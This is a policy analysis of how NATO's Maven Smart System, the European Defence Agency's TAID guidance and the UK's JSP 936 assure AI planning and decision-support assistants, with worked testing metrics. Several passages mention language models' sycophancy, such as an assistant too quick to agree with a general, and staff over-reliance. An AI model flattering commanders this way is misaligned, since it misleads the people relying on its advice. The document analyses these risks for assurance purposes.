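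Allies revised the AI strategy in July 2024, partly because generative AI had become powerful and widely available. They considered it vital to use these technologies, where applicable, as soon as possible. They also wanted a growing range of standards, assessment templates and review processes, and the "key elements" of an alliance-wide landscape for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. This landscape would use test centres affiliated with the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), NATO's programme for start-ups. The centres should be able to determine whether people can use an application safely and in line with NATO's principles under varied technical, procedural and operational conditions.

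The testing goals were sensible, but NATO was at an early stage. Under the revised strategy, it still had to find out which testers, laboratories and certification bodies existed and how mature they were before it could develop "a baseline recommendation of best practices" for testing and certifying AI. The strategy also listed accountability in human-machine teaming and the problems of using civilian products in a military setting among the issues that merited attention. Both apply directly to a headquarters that buys a commercial language model.

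In autumn 2024 Matthew Johnson, then the Pentagon's director for responsible AI, announced that his team had worked with NATO to develop a version of the Pentagon's responsible AI toolkit for the alliance, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*. The Pentagon's toolkit is an interactive checklist that takes programme managers through laws, ethics and good practice. For the NATO version, Johnson's team matched the questions to the alliance's principles and data life cycle. The Pentagon published its own toolkit, but the NATO version is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains a question about staff who accept wrong answers.

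By late 2026, NATO had its principles, a review board and an unpublished toolkit. It is less clear whether it had a certification standard. In slides from 2026, SHAPE's chief data officer, Gustave, lists a "Certification Standards Framework" in an overview of NATO's responsible AI policy. This may mean that a standard exists, or that NATO has a framework for writing one. NATO has not announced a finished standard, a system that has passed it, or the baseline recommendation on testing.

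The leaders of AI projects are supposed to complete periodic self-assessments of how well they follow the principles, a procedure that does not depend on the standard. NATO's own bodies must comply with the standard "once issued". Self-assessment is a weak check when the project leader's main task is to get the system into service, but it produces a document that an assurer inside NATO can ask to see. Member states may use the board's tools in their national programmes but do not have to.

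### What the 2026 digital strategy makes mandatory

In January 2026 NATO included AI in a broader policy, the Alliance Digital Strategy, which covers networks, data, software and training up to 2035. Under its most important provision on AI, NATO's digital services "shall" promote and accelerate the wide use of AI, "with consideration for" the Principles of Responsible Use.

This wording is weaker than the allies' 2021 commitment to develop AI "in accordance with" the principles, because a staff officer can consider a principle and then decide against it. Elsewhere, the same strategy lists "adhering to principles of responsible use" among NATO's priorities, and it never repeals the earlier commitment. The drafters probably did not intend to downgrade the principles. But an assurer who wants to insist on testing would do better to cite the 2021 text, since a project manager under time pressure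 will cite the newer one.

The obligation to follow the strategy depends on whose system it is. NATO's own commands and agencies, which the alliance calls the NATO Enterprise, "shall strive" to achieve the strategy's objectives and apply its strategic principles. These principles cover matters such as cloud computing and procurement, and are separate from the Principles of Responsible Use. The sentence on AI is one of the strategic principles, so SHAPE is bound by a rule to promote AI that includes a duty to take responsible use into consideration.

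Member states are only "advised and strongly encouraged" to align themselves with the strategy, where appropriate. But the advisory framework "becomes mandatory" when a state joins a federated network for a NATO-led operation or for political and military consultation. Such a network links the separate systems of several countries under common technical standards.

If a Polish corps uses its own planning assistant at home, Poland can choose whether to follow NATO's advice, but it must comply once the corps connects to the network of a NATO operation. This obligation has practical force for data formats and security, because a system that uses the wrong format will not connect. For AI, the mandatory text is the same sentence about promoting wide use with consideration for the principles, which the Polish staff could arguably satisfy with a memo. The strategy does not require them to show the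 other headquarters on the network how often the assistant is wrong, even though its output may end up in those headquarters' plans.

NATO intends to measure progress by tracking security controls, the share of staff with digital certificates, and the operational gains it attributes to AI and to "automated assisted decision-making systems". It may add indicators later, but none of the initial ones would record cases in which staff followed a bad recommendation.

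NATO's plans for training are more promising. It wants a "critically thinking" workforce and a structured curriculum that includes effective interaction with AI-enabled systems, "ensuring responsible use and trust in machine-supported operations". A good instructor could use this mandate to teach people when to distrust an AI system's draft.

Finally, under the strategy, NATO would adapt existing "operational and security accreditation processes" so that new tools reach operations sooner. It could also add tests of AI output to accreditation, but the surrounding text is about speed and a "fail fast, learn faster" approach, so NATO seems more likely to shorten the process than to make it more thorough.

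### How NATO bought Maven

The Maven Smart System grew out of an American project in 2021 that used AI to search surveillance video for targets. It combines data previously held in separate, often incompatible databases. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*, a staff officer can look in one place for a friendly unit's supplies, targeting data on an adversary or social media reports of unrest. Palantir later added large language models.

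*NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), from the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs much of the alliance's software, records that the agency completed the purchase of Maven on 25 March 2025. NATO had formally identified the requirement only six months earlier. NATO did not disclose the price, and it planned to start using the system within 30 days of announcing the deal. Janes quotes a press release that gives the system's purposes as "intelligence fusion and targeting, battlespace awareness and planning, and accelerated decision-making". NATO therefore bought Maven as a decision-support system from the start, not merely as a database.

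RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) reproduces a comment to the Financial Times by an analyst at the London defence think tank, who called the six-month acquisition "insane by defence standards" for its speed. The analyst added that procuring, certifying and deploying software typically takes years, by which time it is often out of date. This is a fair argument for buying quickly, but it also raises the question of which parts of the usual certification NATO shortened, postponed or omitted.

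Staff first used NATO MSS in an exercise during STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2025, in May 2025. That August, more than 100 people attended training, with separate versions for general users and developers, at the Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, the Norwegian base from which NATO directs its largest exercises. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) describes the next exercise, STEADFAST DUEL 2025, as Allied Command Operations' "first real test" of the technology. Maven was already in use across the command by then. STEADFAST DUEL 2025 was also the first NATO exercise to train all three joint force commands simultaneously.

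### What the system contains

Colonel Arnel David of the US Army directs Task Force Maven, the small team at SHAPE that runs the project, and Gustave's title is task force lead. In spring 2026 David reported that the team had connected 15 systems to Maven in less than a year, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). By July Maven had more than 10,000 users. That number shows how widely NATO has distributed it, but not how many people use the AI features or for what.

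The number of applications is less certain, but about 50 is a safe estimate. David put it at just under 50 in the spring. In June, however, he wrote on social media that staff had built and deployed more than 50 during 2025 alone (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*).

Many of the people who build these applications are users rather than professional programmers. At a hackathon at SHAPE in November 2025, teams received a day of training, then spent three days building tools for immediate use. NCIA (2025) reports that organisers chose five teams from 31 proposals. David expected "hundreds of builders" by the end of 2026. DIANA has also picked ten prototypes for Maven from 425 submissions. So far, DIANA's visible contribution to Maven is new software, and NATO has not announced that a DIANA test centre has tested any of Maven's AI.

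An advantage of this approach is that planners who build tools for their own sections know what those sections need, which is what validation is supposed to establish. But under the reliability principle, each application is a new use that needs its own definition and tests, and NATO has not explained publicly who collects the evidence for each one.

Maven can work with many language models. SHAPE names models from the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta, and plans to add others. Gustave's slides list Mistral Small and Meta's Llama as deployed. Testing one model provides little evidence about the next, which is a problem each time NATO replaces a model.

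Several of the AI uses in Gustave's slides involve core planning work. In one, software reads raw intelligence reports, identifies people, places and equipment, suggests how they are related, and helps build the enemy's order of battle, a list of its units and how they are organised. Wargames and simulations then use that list. If the software counts the same tank battalion twice because two reports spell its name differently, the staff will test their plan against an enemy force with one battalion too many. Gustave also proposes using AI to catch such duplicates, which would help, provided someone checks how well it works.

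In another example, AI cleans data on the forces of all 32 nations so a commander can see which are ready to carry out a plan. A language model answers questions about the results. Gustave also describes AI methods that fill in missing data, for example by estimating a vehicle's fuel use from its speed and the terrain. Even if the estimate is good, a staff officer who sees 400 litres in a table needs to know whether a unit reported that number or a model estimated it. The slides include a tool for data lineage, which records where data came from and what happened to it. If the tool marks every estimate, it would be some of the best evidence of traceability NATO could offer.

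Gustave suggests using generative AI to develop courses of action by creating millions of extreme scenarios and testing a plan against them. This is a good use for a technology prone to sycophancy, because the software is used to find fault with the plan. But the number of scenarios matters less than whether they are plausible. Testing a plan against a million variations of an enemy attack from the east, for example, would not prepare anyone for an attack from the sea.

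### Whether Maven is fully operational

Published reports differ on Maven's status. Rozouvan and SIGNAL Media report that it reached full operational capability in June 2026, but Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* stated on 30 November 2026 that it had reached initial operating capability earlier in the year. In military procurement, a system with initial capability is usable in a limited form, while full capability normally means that the users have everything they ordered and can operate and maintain it.

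SHAPE's own announcement uses neither term and instead describes the milestone, reached on 22 June, as "full technical operational capability" (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, 2026). Four days later, Bart van Miert, NCIA's acting chief operating officer, confirmed in a letter to SHAPE's vice chief of staff, Lieutenant General Ludovic Pinon de Quincy, that Maven had reached this milestone and met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements.

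Most of the news coverage dropped the word "technical", but NCIA confirmed only that it had delivered a working system that met the customer's requirements. SHAPE still expected "further implementation" across its subordinate headquarters before the system was in full use. Forces News reports that everyone in Allied Command Operations can now use Maven but that some officers prefer not to. Its reference to initial capability probably describes this unfinished adoption or an earlier milestone. SHAPE's wording is the most reliable because it comes from the headquarters that received the letter. As of December 2026, Maven is technically complete and has permission to run on the classified network, but its use is still spreading through the command.

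### What each approval examined

After the June announcement, David described the accreditation as "full authorization to operate NATO MSS for everything, including exercises, missions and activities". The public record supports a much narrower claim than that somebody has tested Maven's advice and found it good, which is what a commander might conclude from this description.

| Decision or check | Who is responsible | What it covers | Public evidence for Maven |
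|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | NCIA | Whether the system met Allied Command Operations' requirements | Date and letter announced, requirements unpublished |
| Security accreditation | NATO Security Accreditation Board | Whether the system can protect information on the classified network | Result announced |
| Risk or impact assessment before deployment | NATO | Risks or effects of using the AI | None |
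| Self-assessment against the principles | Project leaders | Adherence to the six principles | None |
| Certification standard | NATO's own bodies | Whether the team followed a responsible process | None, and no finished standard announced |

The Security Accreditation Board's approval is very important for a system that holds the secrets of 32 countries, but it does not show that the system's summaries are complete.

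Effective access controls can make an assistant's advice worse. Maven restricts access according to each user's identity and each document's classification. If its assistant applies those limits, as it should, it cannot use reports that the person asking is not allowed to see. Two officers could then ask it the same question and get different answers, with no indication in either of what is missing. An accreditor who checked only for leaks would pass the incomplete answer, so a test of the advice would have to include users with different clearances.

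NCIA's letter is harder to judge because NATO has not published the requirements it refers to. If Allied Command Operations asked for, say, summaries that retain 95 per cent of critical reports, meeting "all requirements" would be strong evidence of quality. If it asked for connections to particular systems, fast searches and access controls, meeting them would not show that the system's advice is good. An assurer should therefore read the requirements before relying on the letter.

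The exercises might have supplied better evidence. SHAPE reports that staff tested the platform extensively over a year, including in STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026, which ended in May. Staff from every headquarters in Allied Command Operations took part, and the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 Concludes* (2026) calls the exercise an excellent opportunity to practise with Maven. But the centre's commander, Major General Ruprecht von Butler, described tests of only two functions, automated scripting and the responses of opposing forces. These functions helped the organisers write the exercise and play the enemy, so their performance does not show whether Maven gives good advice to the people being trained.

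To assess the advice, the organisers would have needed a different test, such as planting a contradiction in the intelligence and recording how many planning groups noticed it with and without the assistant. NATO has not reported such a trial or an error rate for Maven's summaries or recommendations.

Some of this evidence may exist in classified form. A headquarters has good reasons not to tell Russia which kinds of reports its software tends to overlook. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an Atlantic Council study made with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, recommends that NATO hide its sensitive AI assets from adversaries, provided that this doesn't erode accountability inside the alliance. Secrecy towards Moscow does not prevent SHAPE from showing the results to a Dutch or Canadian officer whose soldiers depend on them. That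 officer could reasonably ask for:

- the requirements that NCIA's letter refers to, and the tests that showed Maven met them
- the risk or impact assessment, with its date
- the latest self-assessment against the six principles, and the name of whoever reviewed it
- for each application in use, a definition of its purpose and the results of testing it for that purpose

NATO should be able to produce those documents quickly if they exist. If they don't, it put Maven, its main AI decision-support system, into service without the checks it had promised in its own policies.

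### The case for speed and the case for caution

The officers who run Task Force Maven believe waiting is dangerous. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, argues that some of the world's most combat-experienced soldiers now serve in countries hostile to NATO, and that the alliance can make up for this only by combining its members' data. NATO has been trying to connect its members' networks since the war in Afghanistan, but Lubecke considers the progress slow and painful. Task Force Maven, by contrast, reaches its milestones in days or weeks. It has done so with eight people, although Palantir's engineers and specialists from NCIA and Allied Command Transformation also work on the software.

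This argument is strong when applied to connecting data. Staff who copy figures by hand between incompatible databases also make mistakes, and nobody measures those either, so the old process is not necessarily safe just because it is slow.

The case for learning by trial and error is weaker for AI advice. It is obvious within a day whether two databases are connected, but a summary's omission of one important report in fifty may go unnoticed for a year. The approach David describes in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, "just breaking things and playing with things", would not reveal the fault. Lubecke also wants machines to pass data directly to other machines, so that "the human can only get involved when they have to". Lubecke adds that people must keep enough control to change the outcome if a battle is going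 badly, but by then the errors that matter may have occurred several steps earlier.

Lubecke calls Maven "combat-proven". Press reports credit the American version with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. That figure is evidence of speed and volume, but it does not establish how many of the targets were correct. It also concerns the American version, whereas NATO's has its own data, applications and models.

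The most relevant warning comes from Kunertova's study, which drew on interviews and a workshop with experts and so offers informed judgement rather than measurements. The participants considered people the most vulnerable part of an AI-enabled system, ahead of data, algorithms and computing power, partly because of cognitive bias and the loss of skills they no longer practise. Decision-support systems can also narrow a commander's choices by highlighting some options and obscuring others. Kunertova recommends continuous AI training for commanders, which she calls an "instrument of restraint", and wants headquarters to keep rehearsing backup ways of passing information.

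The task force's best evidence of care is Maven's data tagging. A country that gives NATO an image can restrict its use, and until now NATO has relied on staff to remember the restriction. Maven can attach the restriction to the image itself. Lubecke gives the example of a commercial image tagged "not for targeting", which the software then keeps out of the targeting process. This is an improvement because the software enforces what NATO has promised an ally. The system follows two NATO standards for labelling information, STANAG 4774 and 4778.

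Tags need testing as well, because a filter that keeps information out of targeting may keep out a reason not to strike. The restricted image might show a school bus parked beside a warehouse that the staff propose to strike. The supplier did not want NATO to use its pictures to choose targets, but would presumably not object to their use in sparing one. Unless the rule includes an exception, the officer preparing the strike won't see the bus. The senior officer whom Janes interviewed was right to urge care about "pouring data in and pulling data out".

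The public dispute about Maven has mostly concerned Palantir. In 2026, the Dutch House of Representatives called for an alternative to the company's products within two years. France tested its own AI command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, asked whether to "adopt Maven blindly" or look for other solutions.

David calls much of the criticism misinformation. He argues that NATO has "full sovereignty" over the system because it owns the data, runs Maven on its own servers and controls every update. Fiona Bradley of Palantir adds that NATO owns the software too, and that Palantir does not own or trade its customers' data. These are good answers to the fear that an American company could read NATO's secrets, but they address dependence on a supplier less fully, since owning a copy of a program does not give NATO the engineers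 who know how to improve it. Neither the critics nor the defenders have produced evidence about whether Maven gives good advice, and a European replacement would have to be tested for this too.

Control over updates is valuable because it lets NATO refuse one until somebody has tested it, though NATO may not use that power. David's main worry in November 2026 was the "frozen middle", officers of roughly his own rank who would rather stick with PowerPoint. He told Forces News that the generals and admirals are already convinced. Some of the reluctant colonels may simply dislike change. Others may be the people who still open the original reports, and it would be worth asking them why they hesitate before trying to change their minds.

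## The European Defence Agency's guidance and EU headquarters

The AI Act excludes military systems, so EU governments have common guidance on assuring them but no common law. In May 2025, the European Defence Agency (EDA), which helps member states develop military capabilities together, published the white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (TAID) with a set of technical annexes. TAID goes into much more engineering detail than NATO's six principles, and an assurer can sometimes use it to turn a vague worry about a system into a test. Its use is voluntary, and it is intended for defence ministries and companies rather than the EU's own headquarters.

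### Who wrote it and what the approval means

Volunteers from industry, universities and a few defence ministries wrote TAID. Of its 16 listed authors, ten work for companies such as Airbus, Thales and MBDA, and three for the Italian and Romanian ministries. The working group sent its text to the EU's defence ministries in December 2024. They approved it, and the agency published it five months later.

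TAID is not binding, even though EU defence ministries approved it. The working group offers its recommendations as food for thought, "without raising any commitment or obligation from the Member States". A vendor could truthfully tell a buyer that its product follows guidance approved by the ministries, but a ministry that approved TAID can still buy a planning assistant without following any of its recommendations. A ministry can also make any part of TAID binding on a supplier by copying it into a contract, which is probably the best use of the paper.

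The white paper benefits from its contributors' professional knowledge of how companies build military systems. But employees of Ansys and IABG worked on it, and the European Defence Agency's *Reference Frameworks and Toolkits Examples Annex* (2025) has separate sections on products from both companies. The products may well be good, but their inclusion is not evidence that anyone compared them with the alternatives.

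### From a scenario to a list of risks

Suppose the Greek headquarters in Larissa, which runs the EU's naval operation in the Red Sea, wants an assistant that summarises reports of threats to shipping. Under the European Defence Agency's method, the assurer first writes a scenario that describes what the system is for and whether it supports strategic, operational or tactical work. The scenario determines who the stakeholders are. At Larissa, they would include the planners, whoever is responsible for the assistant's legal compliance and technical performance, the supplier, and the ships' crews who depend on the plan.

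Writing the names down is useful because a military buyer usually takes over the risk along with the system. The working group says this is because only the state may use force. If Greece accepts the assistant and it later omits a warning, somebody in the Greek chain of command will have to explain why they thought the assistant was good enough.

The assurer then lists what could go wrong and judges each event by its probability and severity. The European Defence Agency's *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems Annex* (2025) supplies 18 sample risks as a starting point. For each risk, it lists the possible damage, the system properties affected, and remedies drawn from 16 types. For example, a system could assign high confidence to a wrong answer. This risk affects reliability and reproducibility, and one remedy is to test the system on data as close as possible to real conditions.

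A project should do this analysis before the critical design review, where the buyer examines the detailed design. The designers include a remedy for each risk, and testers later measure whether it works. For example, the designers at Larissa might worry that the assistant will leave out the only report of a missile launcher on the coast, so they make it list every report it did not use. Testers could hide such a warning in sets of reports and count how often planners find it with and without the list. The stakeholders have to understand and accept any risk that remains, called the residual risk.

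The best part of TAID is the way it links risks to remedies and remedies to measurements. This would expose a project team that had promised human oversight but never tested whether the humans caught errors.

The chain has gaps, though. The working group does not set a maximum for the residual risk or name the officer who must sign for it. A headquarters that buys a commercial language model also misses the design review, because the supplier has already finished the design. A sensible substitute is to analyse the risks before signing the contract, while the headquarters can still decline to buy.

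The sample risks also need some adapting. Many of the examples come from image recognition, where testers blur a picture or move a sensor. At Larissa, the equivalent of blur might be a hurried report full of abbreviations and misspelt ship names. The annex's 18 risks are only a starting list and do not include sycophancy, but an assurer can add it and measure it by the flip rate.

One sample risk in the European Defence Agency's guidance is that skilled staff who rely on AI lose the ability to work without it. The agency sensibly recommends continuous training both with and without the system. The guidance links this risk only to transparency, which is odd because an officer can lose the habit of reading original reports however well the supplier documents the software. A better check would be to have planners summarise a set of reports unaided when the headquarters adopts the assistant,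 and again a year later.

The toolkits annex adds a ten-step process for developers, numbered from 0 (first principles) to 9 (monitoring in service), with a review after each step. Technical reviewers from the military customer take part from the early experiments onward. A headquarters that buys a finished product enters at about step 7, integration. It should ask the supplier for records of the earlier reviews, but if the product is a commercial chatbot, probably no military reviewer took part in them.

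The working group expects AI to shift some of the checking from before deployment to while the system is running, partly because an enemy deliberately changes the conditions. For example, the software at Larissa could block any number that does not appear in the report it cites. That check would catch an invented figure but not a missing report.

### Which properties an assurer can measure

TAID includes 45 trustworthiness properties, such as accuracy and sovereignty, which testers are supposed to use as measures throughout a system's life. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness Properties Annex* (2025) provides no metric for 14 of them. For the rest, its guidance ranges from an exact formula to a reference to outside research.

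| Property | Metric in the annex | Use for a planning assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Mean time to failure ÷ (mean time to failure + mean time to recovery) | Calculate from service logs |
| Timeliness | Time since the latest entry in the data | Calculate for each source |
| Repeatability | Standard deviation of repeated results | Works for numbers; text needs a scoring method first |
| Reliability | Five kinds of test | Run them once someone has defined a correct summary |
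| Explainability | How well an explanation answers a fixed set of questions | Possible, but a fluent explanation may be false |
| Controllability | Reference to two international technical documents | Look there for a test |
| Accountability | Reference to related research | Choose a measure from the research |
| Predictability | None | Invent a measure |

The simplest formulas measure the least interesting properties, such as availability. If the assistant runs for 190 hours between failures on average and takes ten hours to restore, its availability is 190 ÷ 200, or 95 per cent, though its answers could be wrong for all 190 hours.

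Accuracy is more relevant but easy to misuse. It is the number of correct answers divided by the total. Suppose Larissa receives 1,000 reports, ten of which contain a critical warning, and the assistant has to flag those ten. If it flags nothing at all, it is still right about 990 reports, so it is 99 per cent accurate. For lopsided data like this, the European Defence Agency recommends the F1 score. This combines precision, the share of flagged reports that really are critical, with recall, the share of critical reports that the assistant flags:

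F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A better version might flag eight reports, six of them critical. Its precision would be 0.75, its recall 0.6 and its F1 score about 0.67, while its accuracy would rise only to 99.4 per cent. An assurer should still check recall separately, because F1 gives a false alarm and a missed missile launcher equal weight.

*Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, a paper by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, describes five tests of reliability. Testers try the system on material like its training data and on material that differs slightly. They also check whether it recognises when material is unlike anything it has seen, whether its confidence matches its success rate, and whether deliberately altered inputs fool it. All five tests make sense for Larissa, where somebody might well plant a forged report, but better scores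 on them may not make a system reliable. If the supplier won't disclose what the model was trained on, nobody at Larissa can tell which reports resemble its training data.

Some metrics do not match the property they are meant to measure. The annex defines a stable model as one whose output changes little when its input changes slightly. But the suggested metric, the population stability index, compares the overall distributions of two datasets. Suppose the assistant rates half of all ships as high-risk and half as low-risk, and a small change in the reports makes it reverse every rating. The two halves are still equal, so the index is zero, which suggests perfect stability.

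TAID gives no metric for several properties that matter a great deal to the people who use an advisory system, including predictability, observability and usability. Yet its human-factors requirements call for predictability and observability in every AI system. A ministry that demands predictability could devise its own test, for instance by asking planners to guess, before they see a summary, which reports the assistant will leave out.

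### Following a use case through its codes

The European Defence Agency's *Use Cases for AI in Defence Annex* (2025) covers nine uses of AI, none of which is a planning assistant in a headquarters. The closest, UC01, concerns a tactical command system whose software combines data from many sensors, evaluates threats and helps select a defence against each one. The annex gives each effect a code, followed by O for an opportunity, R for a risk or N for neutral.

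The analysts use one of the codes, TAID-22:R, for the possibility that the system fails during a mission. Property 22 is reliability, so the code leads to the five tests described above. Reliability also appears under nine of the 18 sample risks, including data drift, in which the world changes after the model is trained. The remedies for drift are to monitor the model in service and to retrain or update it. The assurer can then run the tests, check the remedies and report the residual risk to whoever accepts the system.

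TAID-12:R, the code for explainability, is harder to act on. Operators need a clear view of what the models are doing to understand the decision. The analysts pair explainability with a human-factors requirement for clear feedback about who is in control. An assurer could write a fixed set of questions, such as which sensor detected the threat and why the software ranked one weapon above another, and score how well the explanations answer them. A high score would not prove that the explanations describe what the software actually did.

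Two other codes in UC01 are less useful to the assurer. TAID-11:R (controllability) leads to the two technical documents in the table. TAID-21:O (recognition) gives the assurer nothing to use because the property has no metric.

The letters can also mislead, because an R shows that the analysts saw a risk but not how likely or serious they thought it was. The analysts also mark accuracy and speed as opportunities (O), but the annex contains no test results for the software, so an assurer should treat every O as a claim that still needs proof.

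The second use case, "Failure of a Decision Support System", deals with an outage. Some of the sensors in an air-defence network go offline, the operators have to work harder to piece together what is happening, and the analysts recommend training them for various combinations of failures. A planning assistant in a headquarters is more likely to fail by producing a summary that looks complete but leaves something out, and users would not know to report it. The European Defence Agency comes closer to this problem in its use case on mission training, where the analysts warn that over-reliance on AI may create blind spots in decisions.

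### Standards for a technology that keeps changing

Once the assurer has a list of properties, they need to find standards for them. The European Defence Agency's *Standards and Regulations Annex* (2025) lists 56, about half of which were unfinished when the agency published it, so an assurer should check their current status. Two of the finished standards would be useful at Larissa. ISO/IEC 23894 covers managing the risks of AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation should manage AI generally. Like the certification standard NATO planned, both address how an organisation works rather than how good its product is.

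The annex also lists 27 "regulations", but few are laws. The list includes national AI strategies, the standards bodies of Australia and Brazil, and the agency's own working group on trustworthy AI. It includes the AI Act too, although the Act has an exclusion for military AI.

The European Defence Agency acknowledges that most work on standards for trustworthy AI covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled. Large language models learn mostly by predicting text. The working group therefore recommends developing a standard way to evaluate general-purpose AI for mission planning, threat analysis and decision support, including how often a model makes things up. The headquarters in Larissa needs this evaluation method most, but TAID leaves it to future work.

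### Ethics checks and the European Defence Fund

In its chapter on ethics, the working group criticises the many published lists of values for AI as too abstract to help a developer. Much the same criticism applies to a list of 45 properties, 14 of which have no metric. The group prefers value-based engineering, a method standardised in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. In this method, stakeholders describe how a system will work, identify the values it affects, rank them, and turn each one into a software function or an organisational measure.

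At Larissa, one such value might be the safety of merchant crews. The requirement could then be that the assistant never omits a report of people aboard a damaged ship, which a tester can check. The group also wants a certified "value lead" to oversee every project from start to finish. This person must know philosophy and engineering and show integrity, so candidates may be hard to find.

Projects seeking money from the European Defence Fund, which co-finances military research and development, must undergo an ethics check. This includes command-and-control projects. Under the fund's 2021 regulation, companies assess their own proposals, which the European Commission then screens with help from independent experts before signing a funding agreement. Because the screening takes place before there is a product to test, it provides no evidence of how well the finished system advises its users.

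An earlier EU-funded project, AI4DEF, adapted the EU's civilian self-assessment list for trustworthy AI to defence uses, including decision-making and planning. The European Defence Agency welcomes such lists but notes that a team scoring two out of five doesn't learn from them what it would have to change to score four.

The European Parliament took a broader position in a non-binding resolution of January 2021, which called for meaningful human control over military AI, so that a person can always correct, halt or disable it. Like NATO's principle of governability, the resolution suits drones better than decision-support systems.

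### Whether TAID covers the EU's own headquarters

TAID is written for the member states, especially their defence ministries, and for the defence industry. The EU Military Staff and the Military Planning and Conduct Capability (MPCC) belong to neither group. Applying TAID would be simpler at the Greek headquarters in Larissa than at those in Brussels, because the Greek ministry could adopt it and order its own headquarters to follow it. A similar order to the MPCC would have to come from within the EU's diplomatic service or from the member states that oversee it.

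TAID does not bind the MPCC, so an assurer there should first ask the general who heads both the MPCC and the EU Military Staff which written order applies to the system and who must accept the evidence. The general's staff should also be able to list the decision-support tools that planners already use, including any that came with ordinary office software. If no order covers these tools, TAID's risk method would be a reasonable place to start.

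Any assistant that the MPCC shares with diplomats may also have to comply with the AI Act. The European Defence Agency's white paper has a section on complying with civilian and military rules at once, but it consists of five short notes. One is a question that the working group did not answer: "How to enable the use AI in systems when in peace time?"

### What the agency has done since

The working group expected its recommendations to feed into a second version of the agency's action plan on AI. According to the European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the agency tested AI decision support for air and missile defence in 2025, building on a 2024 project on AI in wargaming. That November it brought governments, NATO, Ukraine and companies together in Tallinn to discuss autonomous systems, and participants stressed the need for secure data, standard training methods and thorough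 testing of AI. The agency also manages 42 projects for the European Defence Fund, worth more than €300 million. These would be an obvious place to try out TAID's methods.

The agency also plans a study of generative AI for defence. The study could start to develop the evaluation method that the working group asked for, if the researchers measure both what language models can do and how well they advise people.

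A headquarters like Larissa is unlikely to build its own laboratory, so someone else would have to run the tests. The European Defence Agency already has a network of more than 300 military test centres, and the working group wants a list of those that can test AI. If one centre agreed to check a language model's summaries against the original reports, that would probably help the headquarters more than adding another property to the existing 45.

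## The United Kingdom's directive on dependable AI

Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) has turned principles much like NATO's into orders for its staff and has named the officials who approve risky systems. It published most of these orders in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). Britain is outside the EU, but it will soon take over NATO's command in Norfolk, and British officers serve throughout the alliance.

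Suppose the British Army wants a planning assistant for the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps, a NATO headquarters that Britain runs in Gloucestershire. The assistant would use a commercial supplier's language model to summarise reports and draft courses of action.

### Which software must comply

The directive clearly covers this assistant, because the ministry's examples of AI in scope include course-of-action development and logistics planning. An assurer therefore does not have to argue about whether it applies, as lawyers do with Article 36.

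The ministry excludes common office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, from the directive if the material they produce carries little risk. The directive therefore doesn't cover a planner's use of Copilot to tidy the minutes of a meeting, but it probably does cover using Copilot to compare two river crossings, even though there is no project team to do the paperwork.

Staff must state in a document that they used AI to produce it. But *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI output. The article covers policy documents rather than operation plans, but an assurer should still ask how the corps would identify which of its plans contain AI-written passages.

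The directive uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for good practice that staff apply as far as possible. The Army must define performance targets for the assistant, but some of the most useful checks on advice are only good practice. When AI supports important or risky decisions, an expert "should" carry out additional checks on its output, and the team "should" identify other sources of information.

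A team that cannot meet a requirement, even one worded as a "must", may adapt it if the team assesses and manages the extra risk. The ministry calls this tailoring. It is reasonable for a technology that changes so quickly, but an assurer should ask early on for a list of everything the team has tailored.

### The five principles

The ministry adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2022 and considers them closely aligned with NATO's six. JSP 936 adds specific tasks to each of the ministry's five.

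*Human-centricity* requires the team to identify everyone the assistant affects, including planners, civilians and the targets of military action, and to assess the good and bad effects on each group.

*Responsibility* requires a statement, for every agreed use, of where people exercise control and who is ultimately accountable. If the corps starts using the assistant to propose targets as well as supply routes, the team must re-examine both control and accountability.

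*Understanding* means that each group knows enough about the system to do its own job responsibly. The ministry acknowledges that individual outputs may be impossible to explain, and concludes, "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." A planner may never learn why the assistant ranked one crossing above another, so confidence in the assistant has to rest mainly on test results.

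Under *bias and harm mitigation*, the team must analyse data, algorithms and models for unwanted bias. Organisations must also create a culture in which people of any rank feel safe discussing an AI system's problems. For example, a captain who suspects that the assistant is too quick to agree with the general would need to feel safe saying so.

*Reliability* covers correct operation, sensible responses to unexpected inputs, and security. The team must define the conditions the assistant is designed for (its operational design domain) and set performance targets for them. The team must then show that the assistant meets those targets, with confidence proportionate to the risk of failure.

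That last requirement affects how many tests the team has to run. Suppose the assistant may omit no more than one critical report in 100. If testers plant 100 such reports, an assistant that omits two in 100 on average still has about a 13 per cent chance of omitting none and passing the test. With 300 planted reports, that chance falls to about 0.2 per cent. These figures hold only if the planted reports resemble real ones and each omission is independent of the others.

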